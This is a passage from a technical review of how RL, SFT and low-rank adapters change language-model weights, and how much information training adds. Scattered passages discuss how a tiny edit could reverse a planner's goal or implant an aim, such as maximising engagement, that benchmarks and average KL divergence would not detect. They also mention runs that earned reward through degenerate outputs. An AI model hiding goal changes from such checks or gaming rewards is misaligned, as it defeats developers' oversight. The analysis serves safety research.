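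For RL, a cosine near 1 was almost inevitable. The squared changes in a matrix's singular values cannot add up to more than the squared norm of the update. If RL moves a matrix by a thousandth of its norm, the list of singular values can move by at most a thousandth of its length, and the cosine must be at least 0.9999995. An SFT update of 15% of the norm, the size Shiromani measured, could have lowered the cosine to 0.989, so the SFT result is informative. But a cosine ignores uniform scaling, and it can stay above 0.9999 while the shape of the spectrum changes by as much as 1.4%. Zhu and colleagues used a measure that detects such changes, which may be why they saw a difference between SFT and RL.

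Qi and colleagues also tested which parts of an update a model's performance depends on. They split each update into changes in the strength of existing routes, new connections between existing input and output patterns, and a remainder outside the original matrix's patterns. When they left out the changes in strength, 24 of the 25 stages that had improved average accuracy on five mathematics tests by at least one point stayed within 4.3 points of the full model. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. It got stuck reconsidering its answers, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

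This does not show that changes in strength are unimportant in the other 24 cases. In nearly all of them, these changes made up about 1% of the update's squared norm or less, and leaving out a random piece of the same size also made little difference. After RL, either of the other two parts, which are orthogonal to each other, could often recover most of the gain alone. As in Cai and colleagues' experiments, different pieces of one update can produce much the same improvement, so it may be wrong to look for a single place that stores what the model learned.

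### Same positions, different directions

Separate RL runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights, but Wu and colleagues found that the runs' updates are nearly orthogonal. Both can be true because orthogonality depends on the sign and size of each change, not only on which weights change. For example, if one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the products of the paired changes sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the updates are orthogonal.

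Wu and colleagues think that each RL run finds its own shortcut through the weights. When they merged two seven-billion-parameter RL models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell below the average of the two originals, whichever standard merging method they used. Merging two SFT models raised accuracy, but those models started out weaker and so had more room to improve. Orthogonality can't fully explain the failure of the RL merge. Hoy and colleagues blended a GRPO model with an evolution strategies model whose update was almost exactly orthogonal to the GRPO update, and accuracy held up at every mixture they tried.

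Two nearly orthogonal updates might still share their most important part. Suppose two runs have the same leading route in some matrix, with 19% of each update's norm, and the rest of the two updates is unrelated. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.19² ≈ 0.04. Researchers could check for this by comparing the leading routes directly. If post-training selects the same character each time, those routes should agree across runs.

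### How much of the shape comes from the optimiser

Evolution strategies and GRPO reached about the same accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle but changed the weights very differently. The difference persisted when Hoy and colleagues trained on three more tasks in sequence. By the end, evolution strategies had left 2.1% of entries unchanged, with an average stable rank of 1,078, while GRPO had left 87.7% unchanged, with an average stable rank of 103.

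Most of the evolution strategies update is noise, and its length is easy to predict. If the reward did not depend on the weights at all, the method would perform a random walk with an expected squared distance of

α²Td / N,

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies tried at each step. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30 on a model with about four billion weights. This gives a distance of √7,500, or about 87, and they measured 87.3. The part of the update that taught the model the puzzle is so small beside the noise that the norm, the sparsity and the stable rank say practically nothing about it.

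Evolution strategies are an unusual method, and their noise may hide an ordinary update. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Do We Need Adam?* They kept GRPO, the data and the reward the same and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The results below are for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, with accuracy averaged over six maths and science tests.

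| Optimiser | Accuracy | Weights unchanged | Effective rank measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5% | 91.3% | 88 |
| RMSProp | 71.1% | 86.5% | 85 |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3% | 99.99% | 26 |
| Plain SGD | 70.0% | 99.99% | 26 |

AdamW, a standard version of Adam, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so even weights with tiny gradients take full-sized steps. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is proportional to the gradient, and most weights move too little to register. AdamW also uses momentum, an average of recent gradients. RMSProp keeps the division but drops momentum, and its updates look like AdamW's, so the division must account for most of the difference between AdamW and SGD. Miahi and Belilovsky had warned that their analysis of sparsity assumed an Adam-style optimiser and might not apply to others. Part of the fall in rank follows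 directly from the sparsity, because the rank of an update cannot exceed the number of changed entries, and 0.01% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 1,700 entries.

RL can therefore produce about the same accuracy while changing 9% of the weights with AdamW or 0.01% with SGD. Most of the changes under AdamW were unnecessary for the gain and reflect the optimiser rather than what the model learned. The SGD figure is a better guide to how many weights had to change, but 0.01% of eight billion weights is still 800,000, about 200 times as many as had to change to reverse the toy planner's goal.

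The training data also affect the weight change. In one of Qi and colleagues' chains, SFT and RL started from the same base model under controlled conditions, and the two updates were nearly identical in direction and size. If that holds more widely, some of the usual contrast between SFT and RL comes from the data and the amount of training rather than from the algorithm.

The shape of an update may still matter for side effects. Over the four tasks, Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategies model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

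### Forgetting follows the outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what determines how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with SFT or with GRPO and no KL penalty, and repeated this with dozens of settings. Then they tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less than the SFT models.

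The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict forgetting. A measure on the outputs did:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task. A curve based on this number alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network that the researchers could train to convergence.

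The image network shows why RL stays closer. Its task was to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the right kind. Suppose that the starting network, shown a 4, gives the even digits a combined probability of 80%, including 2% for zero. RL rewards any even digit, so the network can succeed by scaling up the probabilities it already gives to even digits. That moves it by a KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), of log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. If an SFT dataset labels every even digit "zero", the network has to move by log(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9. Both networks would be right every time. Shenfeld and colleagues call this RL's Razor: among the many solutions to a task, RL tends to find one close to where it started.

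Two further experiments suggest that the model's final output distribution matters more for forgetting than the algorithm. SFT on labels chosen to keep the image network's outputs as close as possible to its starting outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off as RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, but a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Hoy and colleagues' first task fits the general idea, at least in that the weight changes were a poor guide to forgetting. The evolution strategies and GRPO models both lost half a point on MMLU despite their very different updates.

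A small average divergence is good evidence that a model still behaves like its predecessor on the prompts that were averaged, but much weaker evidence about rare situations. A shift of 10 nats, the natural unit of KL divergence, is enough to replace a model's usual answer with one it would almost never have given. If that happened on one prompt in 100,000, it would add 0.0001 nats to the average. An edit that reversed the toy planner's goal only in such a rare situation could leave both the measured divergence and the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

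## How far low-rank adapters reproduce full post-training

When RL can change every weight, the update has nearly full rank. Yet in Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-one adapters did just as well on mathematics as RL on all the weights. These findings are compatible because updates of very different ranks can lead to the same performance.

An adapter that performs as well as full training is not evidence that full training makes a low-rank change. Suppose a task requires only that the diagonal entries of the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix add up to 1. Gradient descent on the whole matrix, starting from zero, raises every diagonal entry to 1/4,096, which gives a full-rank update with a norm of 1/64. A rank-one adapter abᵀ does the task equally well if a · b = 1, but its norm is then at least 1, or 64 times as large. The full-rank update adds about 0.02% of every input to the output,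 while the rank-one update adds nothing for inputs perpendicular to b and a great deal for inputs along b.

### Rank one against full training

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For each condition, the researchers tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. The best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full training, so using the same rate for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

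The best rate hardly depended on the rank, which follows partly from how they scaled the adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA = W + (α/r)(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ),

with α fixed at 32. On average, the first training step changes each of the r pieces by the same amount. Dividing by r turns their sum into an average, so the expected first change to the matrix is the same at every rank.

Thinking Machines ran its main RL experiments on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rather than a Qwen model, because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics. It trained the model on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of RL, and the adapters worked well over a wider range of learning rates. A larger experiment on Qwen3 8B, with harder problems, gave nearly identical learning curves for all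 ranks and full training. Results were also similar on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which were not in the training data. With both methods, the models' answers grew longer and began to include backtracking and checks. Thinking Machines had expected RL to need little capacity, since each answer earns only one score.

In SFT on instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters reduced the prediction error as quickly as full training did. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then slowed down after a number of steps that depended on the rank, as if they had run out of capacity. Large batches, in which the model sees many examples before each step, also hurt adapters more than full training, and raising the rank did not help. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, although the two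 had about the same number of trainable parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse in RL.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, repeated part of the RL experiment in a guide to its training library. It trained the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with a rank-one adapter and with full training, and the average reward followed the same curve for both. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one company's software. But the guide compares only rewards on training problems, so it doesn't show that the two models do equally well on new ones. It also covers only one model, at one learning rate per method.

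*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) compared low-rank adapters with fully trained models released by other groups. All of them started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On six tests, four of the five adapter models averaged higher than their fully trained counterparts, in one case by 50.6% to 41.6%, and the fifth was 0.4 points behind. The comparison favours the adapters, though, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each of their own runs but only a single released checkpoint of each fully trained model. Rank made little difference, with averages between 47.0% and 48.9% for ranks 4 to 64.

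Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapters mostly learn the format of a reasoned answer and leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Their best checkpoints came just before or around the point where the reward for correct formatting became unstable. This timing is weak evidence for their hypothesis, because accuracy showed no turning point there.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Even a rank-one adapter has about three million trainable numbers in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an earlier one called LoRA-XS, which takes the r strongest routes of a pretrained matrix, UΣVᵀ, freezes them, and trains only a small r by r matrix R that remixes them:

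W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

TinyLoRA goes a step further and sets

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_u P_u,

where each P is a fixed random matrix and only the numbers v are trainable. Several weight matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5 7B has 196 matrices to adapt, seven in each of its 28 layers, so 196 trained numbers come to one per matrix. With 13, about 15 matrices share each number. Training then amounts to setting 13 dials, each of which controls the strength of a preset random change to a group of matrices.

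Thirteen numbers can have such a large effect partly because the pretrained weights supply the rest of the update. The numbers change matrices throughout the network. In the main experiments, where r was 2, they act only through the two strongest directions in each matrix. According to Zhu and colleagues, full RL training avoids changing such strong directions. If that is right, TinyLoRA and full training reach similar scores by changing different parts of the model.

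Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, where its accuracy started at 76%. GRPO raised it to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with at least a million. They argue that SFT has to store every detail of the example answers, whether or not it helps, while the reward in RL identifies what matters. But their SFT runs used ready-made answers and their RL runs used the model's own, so the runs differed in data as well as algorithm. SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself would separate the two effects.

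They then trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions. The last column gives the improvement in average score as a share of the improvement from full training.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
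| 392 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 54.4% | 95% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

Before this training, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Training 13 numbers adds 15 points in the first experiment and 3.6 here. The starting scores may differ because the two setups used different prompts or different ways of reading the final answer. If so, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers in the format the first setup required.

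The average gain is more impressive but also uncertain. The first and last rows are another group's results, so small differences in testing may have affected them. Nearly two thirds of the 13-point gain comes from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems.

How well a small adapter works also depends heavily on the model. Qwen's mathematics-specialised 7B model, which had apparently not had instruction tuning, got only 29% of the full gain from 196 trained numbers and 70% from 392. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the knowledge needed for these problems is already in the weights and that training mainly changes the style, for example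 by making answers longer. This is close to the selection view, but it applies to mathematics, and best to Qwen.

### What a rank-one adapter responds to

A rank-one adapter is also easier to study than a full update. At each token, its effect on a matrix's output depends on a single number. Researchers can record that number and look for what makes it large.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) compared a rank-one adapter with full training on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on 1,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1.

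| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full training | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure looks like the clearest shortfall, but it amounts to about three problems out of 30.

The adapter had 448 components, one for each matrix. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activated each component most. The components responded more often than the original model's neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use when reasoning aloud. One responded consistently to "Wait", another to single-letter variables, and another to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names. The language model rated only 22% of the components as having a single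 clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all 448 components together found about 2,000 features, 62% of which had a single clear meaning.

These descriptions show when a component is active, not what it does. Attempts to steer the model with individual components were inconclusive. The researchers often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly. Removing components gave clearer results. Without the attention components, the model still did better than before training, but without the feed-forward components, it did badly on all three tests and fell below its starting score on one. The adapter's effect therefore seems to depend on many components acting together. Because the adapter was trained on reasoning problems, the descriptions also give little evidence about whether a rank-one adapter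 trained for a different purpose could give a model a new aim.

### Equal accuracy, different matrices

An adapter can match full training on a task and still change the weights quite differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the strongest directions of each weight matrix before and after SFT. It used a small version of RoBERTa trained on six classification tasks, and Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics or code.

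Full training mostly kept the original directions and adjusted them slightly. Adapters added strong directions that resembled none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A direction y counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction x_i is below some threshold ε:

max_i cos(y, x_i) < ε.

A random direction would easily count as an intruder, because in 4,096 dimensions its closest match among 4,096 perpendicular directions typically has a cosine of about 0.06. Intruders appeared in Llama adapters of ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics, whose matrices looked much like those from full training.

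This difference affected how much the models forgot. RoBERTa adapters matched the task accuracy of fully trained versions and usually forgot less of what the model had learned in pretraining. With high learning rates, however, adapters acquired many intruders and forgot more than fully trained versions did. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took a Llama model trained on mathematics and weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Task accuracy fell by 0.1%, while forgetting fell by a third. Much of what the adapter had changed was therefore unnecessary for the task and made the model forget more. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

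These were all SFT experiments, and RL adapters may not have the same problem. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a norm of 1, its singular values are typically around 1/64, or 0.016. An update with a norm of 0.001, about the relative size Shiromani measured for RL, is too small to add a new direction with a singular value near the largest ones. But as the diagonal example shows, an adapter may need a larger update than full training does to get the same result. Measuring the intruders in RL adapters would settle whether they have this problem.

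### Where adapters collapse or lag

Increasing an adapter's rank does not always improve accuracy. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained the base version of Qwen3 8B with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 both scored 79.3%, ranks 8 to 32 scored between 76% and 78%, and rank 64 scored 73.1%. Accuracy then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full training reached 77.3% in the same setup, but its average over three random seeds was 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so rank 1 did about as well as full training but not clearly better.

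A rank-256 adapter can represent every update that a rank-one adapter can, so the collapse must come from how training searches for an update, not from a lack of capacity. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to high-rank adapters earning the reward through degenerate solutions without coherent reasoning. Kazakov and Javat are more cautious in the November text. They report that the failed adapters concentrated their changes in a small fraction of the available directions, but add that this can't explain the collapse by itself. The failed rank-256 update was spread over about 18 directions by an entropy-based measure, compared with 14 for the working rank-64 update.

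Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat tried larger batches, but the results got worse. At a batch size of 128, rank 64 fell to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave almost the same result. Sampling more answers per problem did not help rank 256 either. However, Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank, while Thinking Machines chose the best rate for each. Kazakov and Javat also found that a constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines had used without trouble, made every method fail in their main setup. Their setup seems fragile in general, and the high-rank adapters may have needed only a lower learning rate.

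Outside mathematics, on a set of logic puzzles, Kazakov and Javat's rank-8 adapter scored 11.8%, while full training scored 19.1%. An adapter with a different structure, which can make high-rank changes with few trainable parameters, scored 20.6%. They ran each method only once, without a separate search for the best learning rate, but the gap is still a reason for caution about generalising from mathematics. Their results with other models are another reason for caution. The best ordinary adapter on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2.7% on the difficult mathematics problems. They fully trained only Qwen, so we can't tell whether full training would have done better on Llama.

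Small adapters have also performed poorly in small models. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters for up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Rank 8 generally produced little improvement. Rank 256 helped the general-purpose models on MATH-500 but made a mathematics-specialised one much worse. Wang and colleagues had found ranks 4 to 64 about equally good in a model of similar size, though that model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Khan and colleagues' results show that rank can matter, but they did no full training for comparison, so we can't tell how far the adapters fell short of it.

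In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen kinds of adapter and concluded that extreme cuts in the number of trainable parameters severely limit reasoning. That seems to contradict the TinyLoRA results. Both could hold if the number of parameters matters less than what they control. Thirteen parameters that recombine a pretrained matrix's strongest directions may do more than thousands that adjust something less useful. But Yin and colleagues also found that adapters built around those directions do poorly in RL, and TinyLoRA is built that way. Differences in models, tasks and learning rates could explain the disagreement, but finding out which of them does would require a comparison in one setup.

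### Adapters in preference training

There is much less evidence about preference training than about mathematics, and the results are harder to check because a model usually scores the responses. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models with RL on a reward model, updating either all the weights or only adapters on the attention matrices. A larger PaLM 2 model then judged the responses. For the largest model they trained, the percentages of harmless, preferred or correct responses were as follows.

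| Task | After SFT | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 75.5% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Helpful answers | 50% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50% | 85% | 86.5% | 87% |
| Summaries of messages | 50% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Operating a phone interface | 77.7% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Sidahmed and colleagues found that rank-16 adapters performed about as well as full training. Rank-one adapters did well on harmlessness, but they recovered only about 60% of the gain in helpfulness and gave no gain on the phone-interface task. The smallest model lagged even at rank 16, scoring 31.7% on Reddit summaries, compared with 48.4% after full training. The paper describes adapters as equal to full training overall, but its main comparison uses the best-performing rank for each task. The researchers checked the judge against people's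 ratings on only 50 samples.

Other work gives partial support. Li and colleagues cite research in which PPO with adapters matched or slightly beat full training on LLaMA 7B. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank-one adapters were enough to make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model safer while preserving its reasoning, though refusing harmful requests may be an unusually simple change. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found that full training consistently beat adapters in both SFT and DPO, but on a model about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The more than 300 experiments in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) all used adapters, so they can't show how full training would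 have compared.

DPO can amplify a bias in the preference data, and *BA-DPO* (2026) tested whether a rank-32 adapter reproduces this side effect in a model with half a billion parameters. It did when the learning rate was ten times that of full training. The two measures of the bias were 0.95 and 0.99 with the adapter and 0.96 and 0.99 with full training, and the KL divergence was 0.038 with the adapter and 0.037 with full training. At forty times the full-training rate, the adapter amplified the bias even more. The comparison used a single random seed, but it suggests that adapters can reproduce unwanted effects as well as intended ones if the learning rate is right.

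### What equal scores show

If a rank-one adapter matches full training on a test, then that score did not require a high-rank change. It is now fairly well established that rank-one adapters can match full training on mathematics in some Qwen and Llama models. This makes the selection view more plausible for the skills these tests measure, because training so few numbers is unlikely to produce those skills unless the pretrained network already has most of what they require.

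Models with equal scores can still differ, even on the test itself. Two models that each get 78% of the problems right could fail on entirely different problems, so that only one of them is right on 44% of the problems. They may also have diverged from the starting model by different amounts. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that, in models with one to three billion parameters, adapters trained without a KL penalty kept their accuracy but diverged more from the starting model at higher ranks. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that models that diverge more would also forget more.

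The scores are even weaker evidence about goals. Full training might teach a model to solve problems and also give it an aim that a mathematics test doesn't detect, while an adapter with the same score might teach only the problem-solving. The adapter could also be the one that introduces a new aim, since a rank-one edit was enough to reverse the toy planner's goal. Researchers could look for such differences by training an adapter and a full model on the same rewards, then comparing them in situations where the reward doesn't match the developer's intentions, such as a programming task with tests that are easy to cheat.

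## How much information a new goal or skill needs

RL can reach about the same accuracy by changing 9% of a model's weights or 0.01%, depending on the optimiser, so information may be a better measure of what training adds than the share of weights changed. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information in a training stage is the length, in bits, of the shortest message that would let someone with the base model produce a model as good as the trained one.

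Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model while adding little information per weight. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 30 million bits. Anyone with the base model, the data and the training code can repeat the run, so the update contains little more information than the data, or about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

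The length of a message also depends on what the receiver already knows. "Answer like Sherlock Holmes" is enough instruction only for someone who knows the stories. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to bring out much of the reasoning ability of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions a quarter of that size or smaller improved only slightly or got worse. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model revised its answer to each problem after asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. Ten answers or fewer closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, which is too few to spell out a solution, so the small model must have been able to write most of it already.

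### At most one bit per episode

Thinking Machines used a calculation of this kind to predict that tiny adapters would be enough for RL. In SFT, every token of an example gives the model some information. In RLVR, each answer, or episode, gets a single score, which provides at most one bit if it can only be pass or fail. The company's run on competition problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the scores provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for the same model has about three million parameters, almost ten times as many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result too.

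Most verdicts are worth less than a bit. If the model passes with probability p, a verdict carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 when p is 50% and only 0.08 when p is 1%. The essay *bits per sample* argues that RL gets far less information per sample than supervised learning for most of training, and that each sample also takes far more computation.

A single surprising verdict can provide more information than the average one. If a model passes one time in 1,024, a pass provides 10 bits, but a failure provides almost nothing, and the average is 0.011 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that one label can rule out all but one of m possible rules, and so supply log₂ m bits about which rule holds. This is correct for a lucky label. But the paper is wrong to add that the mutual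 information between label and rule can be large even if the label's entropy is small, because mutual information is an average and can never exceed that entropy.

Morris and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why SFT needed larger adapters than RL in their experiments. In RL, if the model writes k answers to a prompt, the useful information is at most k times H. The text of the answers contains much more information, but most of it is noise. Features unrelated to success appear in passing and failing answers alike, so their effects cancel out over many samples, while the effects of useful features add up. In SFT, a demonstration isn't marked as passing or failing, so nothing in the data shows whether the algebra or the author's phrasing made the answer good, and the model has to learn both.

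Averaging also helps in SFT, because a quirk of one demonstration is rare among thousands. The explanation works better for quirks that all the demonstrations share, such as the style of the model that wrote them, because SFT rewards learning those quirks whether or not they help.

### What the bound leaves out

The 13-parameter experiment shows how loose the bound is. The run on school word problems used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 verdicts. Accuracy rose by 15 points, even though 13 parameters of 16 bits each can store only 208 bits. More than 99% of the information in the verdicts was therefore redundant or lost.

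Counting verdicts can also overstate how much information there was. Sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 32 would double the number of verdicts, but a program computes each verdict by comparing the model's answer with a fixed answer key. Someone with the base model, the problems, the key, the training code and its random seed could repeat the whole run without being given the verdicts. The size of the key therefore also limits the information, however many answers the model writes.

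*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how people often infer from these low rates that RL can only bring out behaviours already in the base model. AlphaZero is a counterexample. It learned from one result per game, which carried at most 1.6 bits, and its own program generated every result. Its chess skill came entirely from the rules, the training code and a random seed, which take up much less space than the finished network. Computation turned that short description into something complex, but it took tens of millions of games.

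In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student report for a 2026 Stanford course, Gernitis tested the capacity argument more directly. If an adapter's size must match the information in the reward, a denser reward should need a higher rank. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with three kinds of reward, at five ranks and with full training. The model's accuracy before training was 37.5%.

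| Reward | Signals per answer | Rank one | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | one | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Plausibility of each reasoning step (peak) | one per step | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with a stronger model | one per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Denser rewards did not require a higher rank. (The step-by-step runs later collapsed to almost zero, because the model learned to write more and more steps and never answer.) Gernitis concludes that optimisation dynamics, rather than information, determine how large an adapter must be.

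The runs were too short to establish that. Each had 100 steps of 16 answers, with at most 1,536 tokens per answer, so even the densest reward gave at most 2.5 million signals. A rank-one adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and so holds about 2.2 million bits, using Gernitis's estimate of two bits per parameter. If each signal carries about a bit, the experiment barely reached the point where rank one should begin to fail. The accuracy figures also come from only 100 test problems. The first row is still striking, because 1,600 verdicts, or at most 200 bytes, raised accuracy by more than 17 points.

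### What fits in 208 bits

At eight bits per character, 208 bits hold 26 characters of text, which is enough for "Maximise user engagement" (24 characters). The smallest adapters therefore have room to name a goal that could matter a great deal if the network already represents what the words mean and has a planner that can act on them. Twenty-six characters are too few for even a simple search program, let alone what a planner needs to know about users.

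This compares only sizes. The 13 numbers adjust preset random changes to the network, and perhaps no setting of them would produce a model that maximises engagement.

Selecting a persona is usually cheaper than spelling out a goal. If the base model writes as a certain persona with probability p, picking it out takes

log₂(1/p)

bits: 10 bits for a persona that appears one time in a thousand, and 20 for one in a million. This is also the KL divergence, in bits, between a model that always writes as that persona and the base model. At 208 bits, p would be about one in 4 × 10⁶². The pretraining text contains nowhere near that many characters, so at that price "selecting" a persona really means composing one from a description.

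Training may take a long time to find a persona even if specifying it takes few bits. A one-in-a-million persona takes only 20 bits to specify, but RL would have to sample about a million answers to reward it once. The gap between bits and samples grows when success requires a chain of unlikely steps. Twenty steps with a 10% chance each take 66 bits in total, but the whole chain would occur once in 10²⁰ answers. If training rewarded each step, and the model could keep its progress, about 200 attempts would be enough.

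A goal can take little information to specify, for the same reason a persona can. If the toy planner from earlier tracks 10,000 features of each outcome, naming one feature and whether to seek or avoid it takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14 bits, so 208 bits could specify a goal with 14 features. Specifying an arbitrary 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at two bits per weight would take 34 million bits, six times as many as all of R1-Zero's verdicts could supply.

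Useful machinery is not arbitrary, however, and may have a much shorter description. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits are about 665 kilobytes, the length of a long novel, so a limit on information can't rule out that a full RL run builds something new. The limit is much tighter for a 13-parameter adapter. However much computation training uses, everything the model learns in training has to fit into those 13 numbers, so anything else it uses must come from the base model or the preset random changes.

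### Telling elicitation from teaching

Several researchers have tried to measure whether fine-tuning elicits a skill the model already has or teaches it a new one. Donoway and others started by counting the trained parameters, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. By contrast, small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch, a result that Marks and colleagues cite. The paper raises the possibility that the number of parameters needed could help to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

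Donoway and colleagues later replaced the parameter count with a measure in bits, called excess description length. Imagine two people with identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. One of them also has the answers and sends them one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model expects. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The excess description length is the total cost of the messages minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

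EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L(θ*).

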